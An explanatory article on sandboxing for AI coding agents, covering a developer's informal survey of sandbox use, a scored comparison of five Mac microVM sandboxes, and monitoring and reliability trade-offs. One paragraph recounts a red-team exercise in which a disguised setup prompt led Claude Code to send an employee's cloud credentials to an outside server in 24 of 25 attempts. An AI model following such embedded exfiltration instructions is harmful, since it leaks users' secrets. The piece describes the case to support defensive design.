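Some of the most exposed developers do not use a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people to guide the design of SideKernel, and 68 of them used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2 percent) used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one.

The 33 current and former users could select more than one difficulty. Eight said they had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

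Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of any good options, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. An easier sandbox would probably help keep current users but wouldn't reach people who have never thought about using one, whereas turning sandboxes on by default would.

The survey was informal and its sample was unrepresentative. Prasakis recruited people through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security. He expects the true share of sandbox users to be considerably lower than 38.2 percent.

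The figure also depends on what counts as a sandbox. Seven of the people who said they had never used one considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient. Counting them as users would raise the share to 33 of 68, or 49 percent, but some may have assumed that a built-in sandbox was on when it wasn't.

Without a sandbox, a developer relies mainly on the model's judgment and their own. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little reason to find it suspicious. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

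Companies may also hesitate to use a sandbox that their security software can't monitor. The virtual machine where Claude Cowork runs code keeps out the software that many companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect event logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A sandbox can also make a product less reliable. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and left only the code it runs inside, so the agent can now help fix startup failures.

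### Testing for convenience

Prasakis turned the main complaints from his survey into 23 tests and applied them to five sandboxes that run microVMs on a Mac. Each test checked for a built-in way to do something, such as reading a shared file, opening a network port or keeping installed packages after a restart.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total |
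|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he developed SideKernel, chose the tests and ran them himself. To limit the bias, he fixed the criteria in advance and gave only a pass or a fail, with separate notes on how awkward each feature was to use.

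The choice of tests still matters because they all count equally. Only SideKernel passed the two tests that involve copying and pasting between the Mac and the sandbox. Without those tests, SideKernel would have scored 17 and Docker Sandboxes 19. Pasting an image into a chat with Claude counts as much as limiting the network to approved addresses, which all four of the other sandboxes can do but SideKernel can't.

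The tests measure convenience, not security, and the two can conflict. SideKernel automatically makes any network port opened in the sandbox available on the Mac, which saves the developer a step when testing a website. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could use this feature to offer a harmful service to the host. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.
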